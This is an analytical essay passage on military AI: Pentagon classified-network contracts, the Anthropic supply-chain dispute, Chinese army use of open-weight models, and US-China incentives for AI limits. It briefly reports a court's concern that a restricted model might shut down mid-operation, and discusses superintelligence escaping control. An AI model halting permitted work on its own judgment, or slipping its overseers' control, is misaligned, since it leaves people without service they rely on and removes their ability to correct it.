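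Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported on 1 May that seven companies would supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It describes them all as frontier AI companies, although some mainly sell chips or computing.

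More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil by then, according to Martin, or over two fifths of the Department of War's target. The site's tools are certified for sensitive but unclassified information, according to the department's launch notice, so much of this use is probably office work, which older models could often do. In November the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

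The 30-day order is good evidence that the Pentagon would oppose a limit on new models, but weaker evidence that those models win battles. The memorandum contains no comparison of how units perform with new and old models, and it includes a request for the AI office to start measuring the effect on missions.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. This was general policy, since the January memorandum required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all AI contracts within 180 days.

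According to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline as the talks failed and threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. On 4 March, four days after the war with Iran began, it received a letter confirming the supply-chain designation. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude directly in their contracts with the department.

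Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that a restricted model could shut down during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It has since asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

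The threat to compel Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon valued Claude highly. But the Pentagon then gave Claude up over two restrictions, which it could do because rivals sold models of similar quality. The dispute is therefore evidence that the Pentagon wants a frontier model on its own terms, but much weaker evidence that it needs the best one. Since it rejected two restrictions from one supplier, it would probably also resist a law that stopped every supplier's next model, although a treaty that also stopped China's would be more attractive to it.

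Military contracts are a poor measure of what is at stake. Anthropic's contract was worth about 0.6 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Open models in the Chinese armed forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) cannot easily buy the best American models, so it turns to Chinese ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, all from six months of 2025. Reuters could not verify all of them, but saw a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

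Some of the work goes well beyond paperwork. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a tender from a unit in Anhui Province for a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence. The system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of Chinese military requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. All these procurement documents show what military units hoped to buy, which may differ from what they received or what worked.

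Open-weight models suit an army because it can run them on an isolated network, where no supplier can impose conditions like Anthropic's. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights.

The tenders show that models some months behind the American frontier are good enough for an army to want, and no later limit could take those models away. But Chinese officers, like American ones, seem to have asked for the strongest general-purpose model they could get, since DeepSeek was among the best developers in China. ETO disagrees with Gupta and Reddie, drawing the opposite lesson and arguing for limits on China's access to American computing. Since the PLA wants large models as well as small ones, chip controls can hold back only part of its plans.

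### Slow adoption or a sudden advantage

Jeffrey Ding's argument about spreading a technology widely also covers armed forces. In *Engines of Power* he and Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, expect AI to change military power broadly but slowly, as electricity did. To use electricity, armies had to develop radios and other new equipment, train people to use them and reorganise around them. They also gained indirectly as factories became more productive. The Pentagon's strategy partly fits this theory. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the strategy as a race to learn and adopt, with diffusion as the deciding factor.

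Others think much stronger AI could bring a sudden and decisive advantage. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND include this among five security problems that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, could create. One of their examples is a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return. They don't predict such an advantage, but they treat it as a possibility to prepare for. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they expect states to fear a rival's superintelligence so much that they would sabotage its development with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

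A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose a country's best model is L months ahead of its rival's. The leader needs D months to put a new model to military use, and the rival needs R months once it has an equivalent. The leader then has the capability to itself for

L + R − D months

Suppose American models lead Chinese ones by nine months and Chinese forces need six months to adopt a model. China would then field a new capability 15 months after American developers reached it. If the Pentagon needed 18 months, as with GPT-4 in the top-secret cloud, China would field the capability three months before the United States. If the Pentagon met its 30-day target, it would field the capability 14 months before China. With leads as short as today's, an army can gain more from faster adoption than from a better model.

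Those who expect a sudden advantage think future AI will change both the size of a lead and the time it takes to adapt to a new technology. Recursive self-improvement could stretch a lead of months into one that no rival can close. AI systems that design weapons, write the software and plan operations could also do much of the adapting that slowed earlier technologies. Ding and Dafoe's account assumes that people and institutions will still have to do that work. Their history cannot settle whether AI will do it instead, because earlier technologies such as electricity could not reorganise a factory by themselves.

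Even a long lead is decisive only if it lets one side disarm the other or defend itself from retaliation. An attacker would have to deal with nuclear submarines at sea and weapons that are not connected to any outside network. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree over whether advanced AI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive abilities to more actors. The second outcome would weaken the case for racing, since an advantage that spreads to terrorists is of little use to the state that created it. Nothing in the Iran war or in current cyber models comes close to disarming a nuclear power, but the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, so present evidence cannot rule out that they could do so.

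### American and Chinese incentives

Koonin's self-interest problem is most severe when states believe that AI could give one of them a decisive advantage. That belief makes mutual limits much harder. If the winner takes everything, even a small hidden violation is intolerable, and each side has to detect a violation before the other can use what it has built. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. According to Ferguson, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that if America doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over".

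The same belief can also lead to war. Ferguson fears that China, knowing it is behind, might act before the United States can use its lead. China could, for instance, assert customs control over Taiwan, which would give it power over the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips.

Fear of losing control of AI works the other way. Let q be the chance that a country which builds superintelligence first loses control of it. Let G be the gain from building it first and keeping control, and H the harm from losing control, both compared with an agreement that neither side builds it. Breaking the agreement is a bad bet if

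qH > (1 − q)G, or q > G / (G + H)

If the harm is nine times as large as the gain, a country should prefer the agreement whenever it puts the risk above 10 percent. If both governments put it that high, neither would want to cheat while the other was complying. They would still need a way to verify compliance, because a government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway may decide to accept the risk and build it too. The agreement also fails if one government puts the risk at 5 percent. Hegseth's memorandum, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", suggests that the Pentagon is less worried than that, at least about the systems it is fielding now.

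Ferguson's case for an agreement does not rely on superintelligence. He wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. Both have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with such models. He also thinks China needs talks now because it is behind and vulnerable, and that the United States cannot afford an unlimited arms race when it pays more in interest on its debt than on defence.

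He notes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its forces until it had caught up with the United States, and China could likewise see an early agreement as a way to lock in the American lead. His proposal partly avoids this problem, since each country could keep its own best models and would agree only to keep them from others. The agreement would still hurt China commercially, because its developers have won users around the world by publishing their weights. Time is also short. He wrote in June 2026, and the early end of Anthropic's 6-to-18-month estimate has already passed.

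Contacts between the two governments have produced little so far. Ferguson doubts that the May 2026 summit in Beijing reassured President Xi. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* is more hopeful and says both countries appear to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models from malign actors. The clearest shared commitment dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which did not require either country to give up any models, chips or training runs.
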